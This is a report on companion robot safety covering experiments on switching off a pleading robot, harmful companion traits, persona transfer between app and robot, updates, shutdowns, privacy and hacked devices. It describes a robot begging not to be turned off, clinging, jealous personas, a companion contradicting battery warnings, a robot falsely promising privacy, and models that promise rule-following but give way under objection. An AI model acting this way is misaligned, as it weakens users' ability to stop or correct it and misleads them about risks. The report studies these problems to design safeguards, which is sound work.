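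People are sometimes suspicious of a generous robot. Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024) had people and robots offer participants either a cookie or a cookie and two dollars. Participants suspected hidden drawbacks when a robot added the money, as people do when a stranger is too generous. Such suspicion could protect someone from a new robot's odd proposal, but it would probably do less against a familiar persona, because its owner has learned to expect favours from it.

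### Switching off a robot that objects

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) ran the experiment closest to the stop-button problem, reported in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*. Eighty-five people, nearly all of them students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They worked with it to plan a week and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept to the task with others. The experimenter chose the robot's scripted lines from another room.

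Then a voice from a loudspeaker told the participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For half of them, Nao immediately begged them not to and claimed to be scared of the dark. Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it.

People who left the robot on most often said that they felt sorry for it (eight people) or did not want to act against its will (six). Three said they had been free to choose. People who switched it off waited an average of 10 seconds with the plea, compared with 4.7 seconds without it. The plea had no measurable effect on the waiting time of people who strongly disliked robots.

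A friendly conversation beforehand did not make people significantly more likely to leave Nao on. People waited longest to switch the robot off, 14.4 seconds on average, when it had been purely businesslike and then pleaded with them. The plea seems to have influenced people more than any bond formed in the earlier conversation. But ten minutes is too short to form the attachment that companion products aim for, so the effect of a bond could still be stronger in a home.

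Nobody was in danger during this experiment, and switching the robot off was optional, so applying the results to safety controls is an inference. If a user hesitates for an extra 5.3 seconds while a robot approaches at 0.48 metres per second, the speed limit worked out earlier for a brief bump to the chest, the robot travels another 2.5 metres. People in pain or fear would probably act faster than students with a harmless Nao. But people often press a stop button before anyone is hurt, when something only seems a little wrong, and a plea could plausibly delay them.

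A maker can avoid this by having the stop button silence the persona as well as stop the motors. A walking humanoid may need a second or so to reach a stable position, but its speaker can go quiet at once. Pressing the button should not start a conversation or bring up a request for confirmation. The button should also be simple to use. Of the 71 people who tried to switch Nao off, 35 needed more than one attempt, and some needed the experimenter's help.

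A companion persona can undermine safety warnings. Suppose a maker's app tells an owner to unplug the robot because its battery may overheat, and the owner asks the robot whether it is dangerous. A language model playing an affectionate character might reply that it feels fine and wants to stay close. The owner would then have to decide whether to believe an impersonal notice or a companion they trust. To prevent this, the maker could deliver warnings through a light, tone or separate voice that the persona cannot alter, and have the robot answer questions about them with fixed text.

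During a recall, the owner may keep talking to the persona for weeks before sending the robot back, which gives the persona more time to influence them. The owner may also expect to lose the character along with the machine. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, call the general difficulty the "empathic shutdown problem", in which people who feel for an AI system may refuse to shut it down even if it allows them to and they believe it is dangerous. They compare this to families who protect a relative who has committed a crime.

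Some evidence suggests that clear instructions from another person can overcome such reluctance. Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which an experimenter urged participants to give a robot electric shocks. All of them went up to the maximum voltage, though they showed compassion for the robot. In the Nao experiment, by contrast, the voice only offered a choice. A recall notice that names the danger and gives firm instructions may therefore work better than a polite refund offer, especially if a person follows up with a call. A remote shutdown by the maker would not require the owner's cooperation, but it could leave someone without a robot they rely on.

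### Harmful traits in a companion with a body

Knox and colleagues analyse four companion traits in detail and fourteen more briefly. They count a trait as harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would be without the companion or with a better-designed one. For each trait they list possible causes, such as training a model to maximise the time people spend with it, and possible effects, such as weaker human relationships. They call most of these causal links speculative, so the list is more useful as a guide to what researchers should measure than as proof of harm.

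One of the four traits is high attachment anxiety, which includes neediness, jealousy and distress when the user spends time with others. The manipulative goodbyes are an example, and one Replika user reported that his companion had said it preferred him not to date anyone else. A robot in the living room can see when a friend visits, which an app usually cannot, and it might sulk or interrupt. Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion should instead encourage the user to enjoy the time with friends.

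Another trait is that the relationship has no natural end. A Replika user quoted in the paper worried about how his companion would go on without him, and other users felt guilty about leaving an account idle. An idle robot would stay in its owner's sight, which could make the guilt harder to escape. One possible remedy is to give the companion's story a happy ending that lets the user stop. For example, some Tamagotchis, the pocket-sized digital pets of the 1990s, found a partner and moved away if their owners raised them well.

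The third trait is a tendency to make people protective, as Nao's plea did. Knox and colleagues recommend that a companion avoid expressing fear or suffering by default and reassure users that being offline does not distress it. They allow exceptions, such as a robotic pet that people are meant to care for, if the benefit clearly outweighs the harm. The fourth trait is that the maker can discontinue the companion, which can cause grief.

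Poor handling of groups is particularly relevant to robots. If a companion cannot tell several speakers apart or remember who said what, its owner has a reason to use it alone. In a shared home, the robot could then draw that person away from the rest of the household, even without criticising them.

The users Chen and colleagues interviewed expected both comfort and trouble from a companion with a visible body. They had kept photo diaries for three weeks, and the researchers added imagined companions to many of their pictures. One participant liked the idea of having somebody around in his bedroom. Another said a companion that occupied space would make him feel more accountable. But a third, who thought of her companion as a friend, would be frightened if it approached silently or moved in ways she couldn't control. She did not want it near her bed or in the bathroom, though she would still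 be happy to text it from the bathroom.

Several participants thought a body would make the relationship more exclusive. One thought switching to another AI might feel a bit like cheating. Another argued that a voice alone keeps reminding people that they are not talking to a human, whereas a body might lead them to stop looking for human help. The 17 participants, five of whom described their companion as a romantic partner, were talking about virtual figures, so their expectations do not establish what would happen with a robot that has weight and can touch.

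Telling users that the companion is a machine may not be enough to prevent these effects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) argues that people may respond to fluent language as if it came from a human-like mind even when they know it comes from a computer. The students who left Nao on had watched the experimenter introduce it and explain its off button. A notice in the app or a line in the persona prompt is still worth having for honesty, but a maker should not rely on it to get an owner to press stop.

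### What companion robots do for loneliness

The main argument for companion robots is that they relieve loneliness, and small trials among older people give it some support. Robinson and colleagues published a randomised trial in 2013 with 40 residents of a care facility in Auckland. One group spent an hour twice a week with Paro, a robotic seal that moves and makes sounds when people stroke it, while the other attended the usual activities. After 12 weeks, loneliness had fallen significantly in the Paro group compared with the other group. Residents also talked about the robot with one another, so some of the benefit may have come from human company.

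A larger trial shows why the comparison group matters. In 2017, Moyle and colleagues reported on 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. Some received the robotic seal Paro, some received Paro with its robotic functions switched off, and the rest had their usual care. People talked to and looked at the working robot more than the switched-off one, but the three groups did not differ on a standard questionnaire about agitation. The trial did not measure loneliness, but it suggests that a soft toy can provide part of what people get from a robot.

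Evidence for robots that talk is weaker. New York State's Office for the Aging reported a 95% reduction in loneliness among older people who received ElliQ, a tabletop companion that starts conversations and suggests activities. The programme had no control group, and people who like a device are more likely to keep using it and answer questions about it. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier experiments, which found that conversations with text companions reduced loneliness mainly because users felt heard. In one of these, people talked for 15 minutes a day for a week, which is too short to tell whether they later see less of their friends.

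None of these trials tested a lifelike humanoid with a romantic or intimate persona. Paro does not speak, so it cannot plead, flatter or give wrong advice, and care home staff are nearby if something goes wrong. Someone who lives alone with a talking robot might gain more from its company because they have less company otherwise, but nobody would be there to notice if they came to depend on it.

A 2008 trial suggests that companions may relieve loneliness without creating dependence. Banks, Willoughby and Banks compared visits from a living dog or Sony's robotic dog AIBO with no visits among 38 residents of long-term care homes. Both dogs reduced loneliness, and residents became attached to both, but the strength of a resident's attachment did not predict how much their loneliness fell. If the same is true of talking companions, makers could remove the clinging goodbyes and pleas to stay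 without losing the relief from loneliness.

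## Keeping one persona across app, robot and software updates

Buyers of UBTech's U1 could start shaping its character in the app months before the robot arrived. By delivery day, an owner may have told the persona about a divorce, given it a pet name and asked its advice every evening. That owner knows how the persona talks before ever seeing it move.

Makers want the app and the robot to feel like one companion, and so do many users, who don't want to introduce themselves again. But the companion has several parts, and some of them should not move to a new body automatically.

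### The parts of a persona

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) proposes a design for software agents that keeps identity, memory and code separate from the language model and the chat window, so a user can replace the model or the window without losing the agent. A slightly different division helps for a companion robot's persona.

| Part | What the user notices if it is lost | What can go wrong if it moves |
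| --- | --- | --- |
| Name and voice | The companion seems to be someone else | The user trusts an unfamiliar body as they trusted the app |
| Memories | It asks about things it has already heard | It mentions a private conversation in front of visitors |
| Learned habits, such as when to joke or how close to stand | It has the right facts but the wrong manner | A habit that suited one body doesn't suit another's reach or weight |
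| Permissions | It asks before doing things it used to do unasked | An agreement about words becomes an agreement about touch |
| Underlying model | It tells the same stories but jokes and judges differently | The old model's faults come too |

Users probably do not give these parts equal weight. Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, argues that someone may happily accept a robot's new hairstyle but feel that the robot has become a stranger if it loses a familiar voice or a shared history. Which part matters most would depend on the relationship. Ru presents this as a theory that still needs testing.

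In one of Ru's examples, memory software might save space by keeping only "the user likes to be comforted" from the whole history of how a user and a robot found a way to comfort each other. Ru worries that the relationship loses its history. The short note could also create a safety problem by dropping a condition, such as that the user wanted to talk but not be touched.

### Experiments on changing bodies

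In *Migratable AI*, Tejwani, Moreno and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when identity and information move between devices together or separately. Their 72 participants, whose average age was 24, acted out a trip to a job interview. Each talked for about two minutes with an Alexa device in a mock home, then with a small mobile robot that worked as a receptionist and led them to a waiting area, and finally with a smart TV.

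The robot and the TV used the home device's voice and panda-like face for half the participants. In a separate split, the later devices already had information that half the participants had given earlier, including their name and how they felt about the interview. This made four groups of 18, with both features, either one alone, or neither.

Besides filling in questionnaires, everyone played a game with each device. Each player had four tokens, each worth $1 if they kept it and $2 to the other player if they gave it away. The trust score combined the number of tokens a person gave with the number they expected to receive. The table shows average scores as a share of the maximum, and a dagger marks a statistically significant difference.

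| Measure | Information moved / did not move | Identity moved / did not move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust, questionnaire | 0.67 / 0.61 † | 0.67 / 0.61 † |
| Trust, token game | 0.50 / 0.33 † | 0.46 / 0.37 |
| Competence | 0.72 / 0.65 † | 0.72 / 0.65 † |
| Likeability | 0.78 / 0.71 † | 0.77 / 0.72 |
| Social presence | 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.53 † |

On both measures of trust, the group that got the same character and the same memory scored significantly higher than each of the other three groups. The table therefore overstates the effect of moving the character or the memory alone, because both "moved" averages include the people who got both.

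Some participants were upset when the robot had the memory of their earlier conversation but not the same identity. One "no longer trusted Alexa" after finding that the receptionist robot had this memory. In a second paper, also titled *Migratable AI*, Tejwani, Katz and Breazeal (2021) ran video of the same participants' faces through expression-recognition software. The software detected the most anger in the group that got memory without identity and the most joy in the group that got both, though such software is a rough guide to what people feel.

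The comment most relevant to safety came from a satisfied participant: "Being familiar with Alexa, allowed me to trust Receptionist and TV agent". Talking to a speaker on a table gives no evidence about whether a mobile robot will avoid someone's feet. This participant had known the character for only a few minutes, and people would plausibly transfer more trust to a robot with the same persona after months of intimate conversation, but the experiment cannot show how much more.

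In *Re-embodiment and co-embodiment* (Luria, Reig and colleagues, 2019), participants acted out encounters with agents that stayed in one body, moved between bodies, or shared a body with another agent. Participants were comfortable with agents that moved, which made the encounters smoother, but had more doubts when a situation required expertise or concentration. Those doubts are healthy when a chat companion has just started dispensing medication, and a very smooth move between bodies might remove them.

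In a longer experiment, nine people visited a robot-equipped house twice a week for five weeks. In the storyline, the companion's mobile body developed a fault and a technician took it away, so the companion ran on a stationary robot until a loan body arrived. Participants' ratings of whether it was still the same companion rose over the weeks, but not significantly.

When the researchers asked what had convinced them most, five of the eight people whose answers they list chose the companion's ability to continue a task it had begun in another body. Nobody chose its knowledge of their preferences. The sample is tiny, but the result makes sense. It matters for permissions because a robot that finishes what the app started is also acting on whatever the user agreed to in the app.

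*Robot Continuity across Embodiments* (Laity, Haring and Holthaus, 2025) reviewed this research and separated signals of identity, such as a voice or a way of moving, from signals that the persona is switching bodies. In one earlier experiment, new users understood the switch best when a face slid off one robot's screen and onto the next. Children who saw two robotic pets active at once tended to think of them as two animals, while a short pause between one pet's activity and the other's helped them see one. In another experiment, with a toy dinosaur, 43% of the children thought there was one dinosaur and 40% thought there were two.

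The review ends with a three-part framework, none of which has been tested yet. MORPH is meant for developing the signals, FRAME for setting out which behaviours and memories have to move, and ARC for measuring users' trust, mental effort and acceptance afterwards. Laity and colleagues found no research on whether users still trust a robot's persona after it moves to another body, or on how the move affects users who are attached to it.

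ARC would measure how much people trust the new body, but a companion robot also needs a check on whether that trust is justified. Laity and colleagues suggest that a robot could explain what it can do in its new body, but a demonstration would be better. Before the maker switches on the voice the owner knows from the app, the owner could watch the robot approach, stop on command and fail at something, all at low speed and in a neutral voice.

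### A permission that means something else in a robot

Suppose a woman has talked to a persona in an app for months. One night she types, "If I've had a bad dream, just hold me. You don't need to ask." The app stores a note that she likes to be held after nightmares and that the persona doesn't need to ask first. From then on, the persona sometimes writes that it is putting its arms around her. If it writes this at the wrong moment, she reads a line she did not want.

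She then buys a walking robot with powered arms and signs in with the same account. At 3 a.m., its microphone picks up a groan. The language model retrieves the note and sends a hug command, which is on the list of permitted actions. The safety-rated control checks the movement's speed and force and allows it.

No component has malfunctioned, but a robot weighing about 40 kg is now bending over a sleeping person who may only have been snoring. She can't see it coming or reach a stop button, and the mattress stops her from moving back. If someone else shares the bed, that person hasn't agreed to any of this.

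Her sentence was a complete instruction for a text character, but for a robot it doesn't specify how hard to hold her, where, for how long, whether she has to be awake, who else may be there or how she can end it. The maker cannot find the answers in the chat history because these questions never came up.

Sexual role-play in an app is an even weaker guide to what a user wants from a robot. Someone who enjoys a story in which the persona pins them down can end it by putting the phone away. The same person may want something different from a machine that can press on them, or may not want physical contact from it at all. A robot should therefore treat imported role-play as conversation and ask again about anything physical.

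Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governable Individuals* that an operator authorises a robot once, based on its abilities at the time, but the robot can later learn new skills or move to another body. They propose a fixed contract that lists what the robot may do and which bodies it may use. The robot can learn freely within the contract, but a new body, a new model supplier or a new type of action needs the operator's digital signature.

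Qin and colleagues have built a research system like this, and they acknowledge that its protection depends on software correctly identifying the effect of each action. In a home, the operator may also be the owner, and if the owner is fond of the persona, they may sign any request from it. The maker therefore has to set outer limits that the owner's signature cannot change.

A workable rule would be for a companion to carry a user's refusals from one device to another, but not permissions to touch. The new robot could use the old note to raise the subject while the woman is awake and has a stop control in her hand. If she later tells the app that she no longer wants to be held, the robot should stop offering at once. A robot that has lost its connection should treat such permissions as expired, since it may have missed a refusal.

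### When an update changes the companion

A software update can also change a persona that stays on the same device. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, so companions that had flirted before the update now replied "let's change the subject".

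Users wrote online about rejection and heartbreak, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company let users who had joined before 1 February go back to the earlier version, which included erotic role-play.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared users' posts from before and after the update and found reactions typical of losing a partner, including mourning and worse mental health. They attribute this to identity discontinuity, the user's sense that the original companion is gone even though the app still works. In their survey of 101 active users, people felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. The researchers recruited respondents from Replika forums on Reddit, so the survey shows how deep such a bond can be but not how common it is.

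Replika was an early case among many. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 changes and shutdowns on 19 platforms, including one companion robot. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose on the related Reddit forums immediately after these events. Several of these reactions were stronger when the change removed something users relied on to maintain the relationship, or when the company did little to help them through it.

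These results do not show how people react to a typical update. Apart from platform closures and loss of access, Do and colleagues included only changes that users were already on record as objecting to. Forum posts are also not enough to diagnose anyone. The study does support the point that a change made for safety can cause distress. In October 2025, for example, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat, following legal pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. Some of those who lost access were very distressed.

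In a robot, the same model may choose both the words and the gestures, so one update can suddenly change both. The companion might speak less warmly and stand further away, or it might reach for its owner's hand more often. Keeping the same persona prompt and memories may not prevent this.

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gave three open models the same persona and memories and tested them in 5,760 runs. The persona was an office assistant that follows the rules without exception, and its memories described three occasions on which it had resisted pressure. In each run, a model stated how it would handle such pressure, chose an action in a workplace scenario, and then received an objection to its choice.

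All three models promised strong compliance every time. After the objection, Gemma complied in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Gemma's rate was significantly higher than the other two, though only narrowly so for DeepSeek. Adding the persona and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 percentage points but made no clear difference to the other models. Adding a note that the model's infrastructure had changed but its identity had not didn't measurably improve compliance.

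The differences are small, and nobody has repeated the test with an affectionate persona or a robot. But the method does show how owners could be misled. If an owner asks their companion after an update whether it will still stop when told to, it will probably say "of course", whichever model is answering, so the maker has to retest what the robot does.

Freezing the persona would spare its owner the shock of a sudden change, but it would also preserve any known faults, such as a tendency to beg users not to leave or to misjudge when to fetch medicine. Qin and colleagues point out that suppliers retire and replace models on their own schedules, so a maker that rents its model may be unable to freeze the persona.

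Separating the software that generates speech from the software that approves actions would let the maker block a dangerous movement the same day without changing the character's voice or manner. This would not fix a persona whose conversation is itself dangerous, such as one that encourages self-harm. The maker then has to change the persona, even if some users grieve.

Companies can soften a personality change that isn't urgent. Do and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which warning people before an immersive AI interaction ended reduced their sense of loss, especially among strongly attached users. Ru predicts that people will also accept a change more readily if they have a say in it, but nobody has tested this for companions.

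### When the service ends

*Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) describes the corporation as remaining "inside the relationship", where it can alter or end the companion. For example, in December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing and that all its Moxie robots would stop working, probably within days. Moxie was a 15-inch robot with an animated face that cost about $800. It was made for children aged five to ten, many of whom had long, rambling conversations with it. As Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) put it, parents had to explain to their children why a beloved companion was, in effect, dying.

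Four years earlier, IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* had reported that 90% of the robot's processing took place on the robot. This was not enough to keep Moxie going, because its conversations ran on a language model in the cloud, according to Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’*, and Embodied could no longer pay for one.

In its *Closing FAQs*, Embodied said that a lead investor had withdrawn at the last minute. It was ending repairs, warranties, customer support and the parents' app, and it could not offer refunds. If someone bought the company or its assets, Embodied would try to give priority to people who had purchased a Moxie in the previous 30 days. Parents who had borrowed money for the robot had to contact the lender about the loan. There was a letter for the children from the "Global Robotics Lab". Embodied also said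 that its terms of service let it stop at any time without notice, and that it was giving notice as a courtesy.

The company also told parents that nobody could replicate the cloud services locally, but within weeks it found a way to run the robot without them. AppleInsider's *Moxie robot may be saved by a last minute open sourcing effort* reported the plan in December, and Embodied then released OpenMoxie, a program that owners run on a computer at home. Owners had to install a final update on the robot before the servers closed, by 30 January at the latest.

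OpenMoxie came with setup instructions, a link to a Reddit group and a TikTok video. In the *OpenMoxie Release* letter, Embodied promised no technical support or patches and gave no guarantee of security. The company hoped the program would preserve children's connections with Moxie, but did not say whether the robot would keep what it had learned about each child.

Do and colleagues cite a study by Cagiltay and colleagues, who found that Moxie's abrupt end burdened families emotionally and technically. They recommend that makers plan for the end of a robot's life, with proper communication, a chance to say goodbye and a way to preserve some continuity.

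Parents could reasonably keep running an unsupported Moxie themselves, since it was small and mostly talked. An unsupported walking humanoid is riskier because someone has to maintain the software that keeps it upright. Its maker could design it to sit down and disable its leg motors when support ends, while a local program keeps the persona talking. An owner who relied on the robot for medicine reminders would also need enough notice to find another way to get them.

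Jibo, an earlier home robot, told its owners itself that its servers would be shutting down. In WHYY's *Be wary of robot emotions; ‘simulated love is never love’*, one Texan recalls that Jibo had begun to annoy her by interrupting conference calls, and that she and her husband had talked about moving it to the guest bedroom. When it announced the shutdown, she said, "My heart broke". A message in the robot's own voice is hard to miss, but it also makes a business failure sound like a dying friend saying goodbye.

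### Copies of people who have died

At the U1's launch, themed "love is eternal", UBTech announced that it would donate 100 robots that copy the appearance and voice of dead relatives and friends. According to *优必选：一场关于“孤独与两性关系”的商业化实验* (艾, 2026), the robots are meant for groups such as older people whose children have left home, parents who have lost their only child, and the families of people China honours as martyrs.

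艾 objects that such a robot lets people put off saying goodbye. It may relieve their longing, but it could also delay their acceptance of the death and their return to other relationships. This is plausible, particularly if someone talks to the copy every day, but 艾 cites no research on bereaved people to support it. A few conversations might help some people say what they never got to say.

The safety problem is easier to predict. A normal persona has to earn its user's trust, but a persona copied from a user's son starts with the trust he built over his lifetime. If the language model gives his mother bad advice about her medication, she hears it as advice from her son. The model can also invent a memory, and there may be nobody left who can correct it.

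This persona faces the same risks as any other. A new model could make the simulated son colder or change his sense of humour. If UBTech ended the service, his mother would lose him a second time, and because the robot was donated, she might have no contract to rely on. Stopping the robot would also be harder. Some people left the robot Nao on because it pleaded with them, and she might leave on a robot with her son's face even if it didn't plead.

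UBTech could reduce these risks before it hands over a robot. It could use a voice other than the copy's for all medical and safety messages. The family could also agree on how long the copy will run and which relative or friend, other than the bereaved person, can switch it off.

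## Cameras, remote operators and hijacked accounts

Several people besides the owner may have some control over a companion robot, such as a relative with an off switch. The maker's staff, a remote operator or an intruder may be able to see through its cameras, and how much they can learn depends on what the robot records.

### What a robot records that an app does not

The table lists what a companion robot can pick up without anyone deciding to send it.

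| Subject | Where the data come from | What they can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rooms | Cameras, and the map a mobile robot uses to find its way | The layout of the home, medicines, valuables, when nobody is in |
| Visitors | Cameras and microphones | Who comes, when, and what they say |
| Bodies | Cameras | Nudity, injuries, a disability |
| Touch | Pressure sensors, the load on the joints | How often someone holds the robot; with UBTech's U1, their heartbeat |
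| Sleep | Microphones, cameras | Bedtimes, snoring, whether someone sleeps alone |
| Sexual activity | Motors and sensors in the device, the app's record of settings | How often, in what way and perhaps with whom |

Few products, if any, collect all of this, but makers of sex toys have already recorded how customers use their products. In 2017, the Canadian company behind We-Vibe vibrators agreed to a multimillion-dollar settlement after customers complained that its app had collected data on when and how they used the toys.

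Buyers of an AI sex doll may struggle to find out what data it collects. Mozilla's *Realdoll X* (2021) lists a microphone for both the doll and its app. Mozilla's reviewers found no privacy policy for either, and the manufacturer did not answer their questions. The review is almost six years old, so RealDoll's newer products may be better documented.

Companies also store what their software infers. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Blackburn (2026), two US senators questioned Miko, which makes a talking robot for children. They pointed out that its privacy policy allows it to collect data on users' "emotional states" and to keep biometric data, such as measurements of a face or voice, for up to three years after someone last used the product.

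### Where one conversation goes

Suppose a woman comes home in tears and tells her robot about a quarrel with her sister. Unless the robot can process her voice and face itself, it sends them to the maker's cloud service, which may pass her words and stored memories to another company's language model. The memory software then saves a note about the quarrel, perhaps with a label for her mood.

Staff may read samples of conversations to find faults, and some toys let parents read what their child said. The quarrel could by now exist as a recording, a transcript, an entry in the model supplier's logs, a memory and a backup. If she deletes the conversation in the app, she may remove only one of these copies. The senators therefore asked Miko how it deletes children's data from backups, logs and other companies' systems.

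Processing everything on the robot would keep the conversation from most of these people, but not from someone who lives in the same home or steals the robot.

### What people expect: the Duke interviews

For the Duke University study *Is it always watching?* (2025), Bell, Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 19 American adults about household social robots in March and April 2024. The 12 women and seven men had an average age of 46. All had owned a smart home device and used an AI chatbot, but about half did not know the term "social robot".

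The researchers combined the features of five robots sold on Amazon into a description of one robot that recognises faces and voices, adapts to its user, and maps and moves around the home. They said a company was developing the robot so that participants would treat it as a real product. The researchers did not mention privacy until the last part of the interview, so participants raised any earlier worries about it unprompted.

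About half of the participants were uneasy about audio and video recording. Only a few worried about the robot's movement, although one imagined it going through her purse and looking at her credit cards. Most had little concern about buying the robot for themselves, but most had at least one privacy or security concern about giving it to a child. They were comfortable with one for an elderly relative, though a few feared that it would get older people to reveal sensitive information. When they imagined sharing a robot with housemates, about half worried that the housemates would access their data. For schoolwork and medical care, they worried more about wrong answers than about privacy.

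One participant assumed that HIPAA, the American health privacy law, would cover a robot used for medical purposes, but it does so only if a healthcare provider or another organisation under that law supplies the robot. Kingery (2025), in *Beyond Black Mirror*, reports the same mistake among people who use chatbots for therapy. No participant mentioned that a language model might memorise personal details from its training data and repeat them to strangers. Participants also tended to think of the robot as another smart speaker. Bell and colleagues point out that a robot's sight, sound and location data are already linked, while records from separate smart devices are not necessarily linked to one person.

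Participants wanted a light or sound to show when the robot was recording, and a way to review and delete what it had stored. Some wanted to cover the sensors or turn them off with a physical switch. Parents wanted their own controls, and one wanted the robot to ask permission before using any image of his child.

A few participants wanted the robot itself to explain its data practices. That would be a mistake if the persona wrote the answer. In 2026, a reporter asked Eiliko, a small talking robot, whether it shared what it heard. It replied, "Your secrets are safe with me", according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026). A security researcher had the full transcript within minutes. Answers about privacy should be fixed text that the maker has checked.

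The Duke sample was small and mostly well educated, and people who have never lived with a robot may find it hard to imagine what would bother them. This may explain why participants weren't concerned about movement. Two of the five robots the description was based on came from Enabot and Energize Lab, and researchers have taken over other robots from both companies.

### When a person takes over

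In teleoperation, a person elsewhere controls the robot and sees through its cameras as part of the normal service. The best-documented home example is NEO, a humanoid that the Norwegian-American company 1X sells for housework at $20,000, or $499 a month. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected the first deliveries to American homes in late 2026. In October, Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры* (2026) described it as on sale but controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

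1X describes NEO as autonomous by default, with human help for chores it does not know. But 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, acknowledged at the launch that operators would do much of the work at first, according to DroneXL (2025). Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* explains that the owner lists the harder tasks and books a session in "Expert Mode". Recordings of these sessions are also used to train the robot's AI.

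Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that owners can use an app to set the hours when operators may take over, and can keep operators out of rooms such as bedrooms and bathrooms. 1X also promises to blur the faces of people who do not want to appear. Operators cannot take control without the owner's approval, according to The Jerusalem Post, though Børnich accepts that there is always some risk of a security breach.

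These are sensible measures, but blurring faces still leaves voices, post on the table and photographs on the wall exposed. NEO also works slowly, so an evening's chores could give an operator a long look at a home. DroneXL describes a demonstration in which the robot took five minutes to load a few glasses and dishes into a dishwasher. Børnich has said that NEO works better the more data its owner shares, which gives owners a reason to accept less privacy.

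Other makers rely on operators. Unitree has told customers that most tasks will need teleoperation to train its robots, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from a little-known website, checked ten promotional videos by six makers in October 2026. Three, all by Figure, included a statement that the robot was acting autonomously. Five, including one by UBTech, did not indicate whether the robot was autonomous or remotely operated.

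NEO's owner books the session and so should know when a person is operating the robot. A visitor might not know, and neither might someone with dementia whose daughter made the booking. Mistaking an operator for software would be more serious with a companion robot. A woman who lets her robot's character hold her hand has not agreed to let an operator do so. She might undress or talk about an affair because she thinks no person is watching or listening. If the operator helps her out of a chair, she may rely on the software to do the same the next day, when it cannot.

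Operators could also find themselves in a sexual or distressing scene they never agreed to. A maker could reduce all of these problems by suspending the persona during a session. The operator would speak in their own voice, without access to the persona's memories, and a light on the robot would show everyone in the room that a person was watching.

### What outsiders have reached

In January 2026, two researchers found that anyone with a Google account could read about 50,000 chats between children and Bondu's AI plush toy, according to Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026). One of the researchers, Thacker, writes in *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* (2026) that Bondu took the web page offline ten minutes after receiving the full report. Bondu restored it the next day with proper login checks, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI toy company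 on child data privacy* (2026).

The senators' staff discovered Miko's exposure while testing one of its robots. They found what appeared to be all of Miko's spoken replies in publicly accessible storage, including those from thousands of conversations with children going back to December 2025. The replies often included names. Miko removed them after the senators wrote on 11 February, according to the Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*.

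In the Eiliko case, Sammy Azdoufal, a security researcher working with The Verge, could access 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all 68,000 active robots, along with more than 31,000 profiles of children. The service had also built character sketches of its users. One described a customer service worker as isolated and finding it hard to trust her family, details a scammer could exploit.

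Azdoufal could also change the robot's memory and replies. After he did so, the reporter's Eiliko got its owner's name wrong, invented a fatal car crash involving both parents, and argued that the Earth is flat. It still advised against getting into a stranger's car, so some safeguards still worked. In a later test, it gave sexually explicit, coercive commands. TechSpot reports that Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposure.

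Outsiders have reached robots that move as well:

- Enabot's Ebo Air, a small home companion, could have let an intruder drive it around, watch through its camera and speak to the family without their noticing. Enabot fixed the flaw, according to Which?'s *Enabot Ebo Air smart robot hacking flaw found, and fixed*.
- Azdoufal had earlier gained access to nearly 7,000 DJI robot vacuums in 24 countries while trying to steer his own with a game controller. Fortune (2026) reports that he could have used their cameras and microphones and drawn up floor plans. DJI has reportedly fixed this, according to Semafor's *Robot vacuum hack exposes live video from 7,000 customers* (2026).
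- A flaw in Shark vacuums exposed camera feeds, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords on some models. A researcher reported it in March 2026, and it was still open on 17 July, according to James (2026), in *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) dates the repair to 20 July.
- Someone within Bluetooth range could take over the movement, cameras and speakers of one version of Unitree's G1 humanoid. Unitree closed part of the gap in July 2026 and released new robot software on 1 September.

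Connected sex devices have had similar problems. In July 2025, a researcher revealed that flaws at Lovense, the maker of the doll Emily, exposed users' email addresses and allowed outsiders to take over accounts. The researcher had reported the flaws in March. Lovense had planned to take about 14 months to fix them completely, but announced a complete fix within days of the publicity. In 2020, the security firm Pen Test Partners found that outsiders could lock a chastity device that had no manual release, made by the Chinese company Qiui. Some wearers later received ransom demands.

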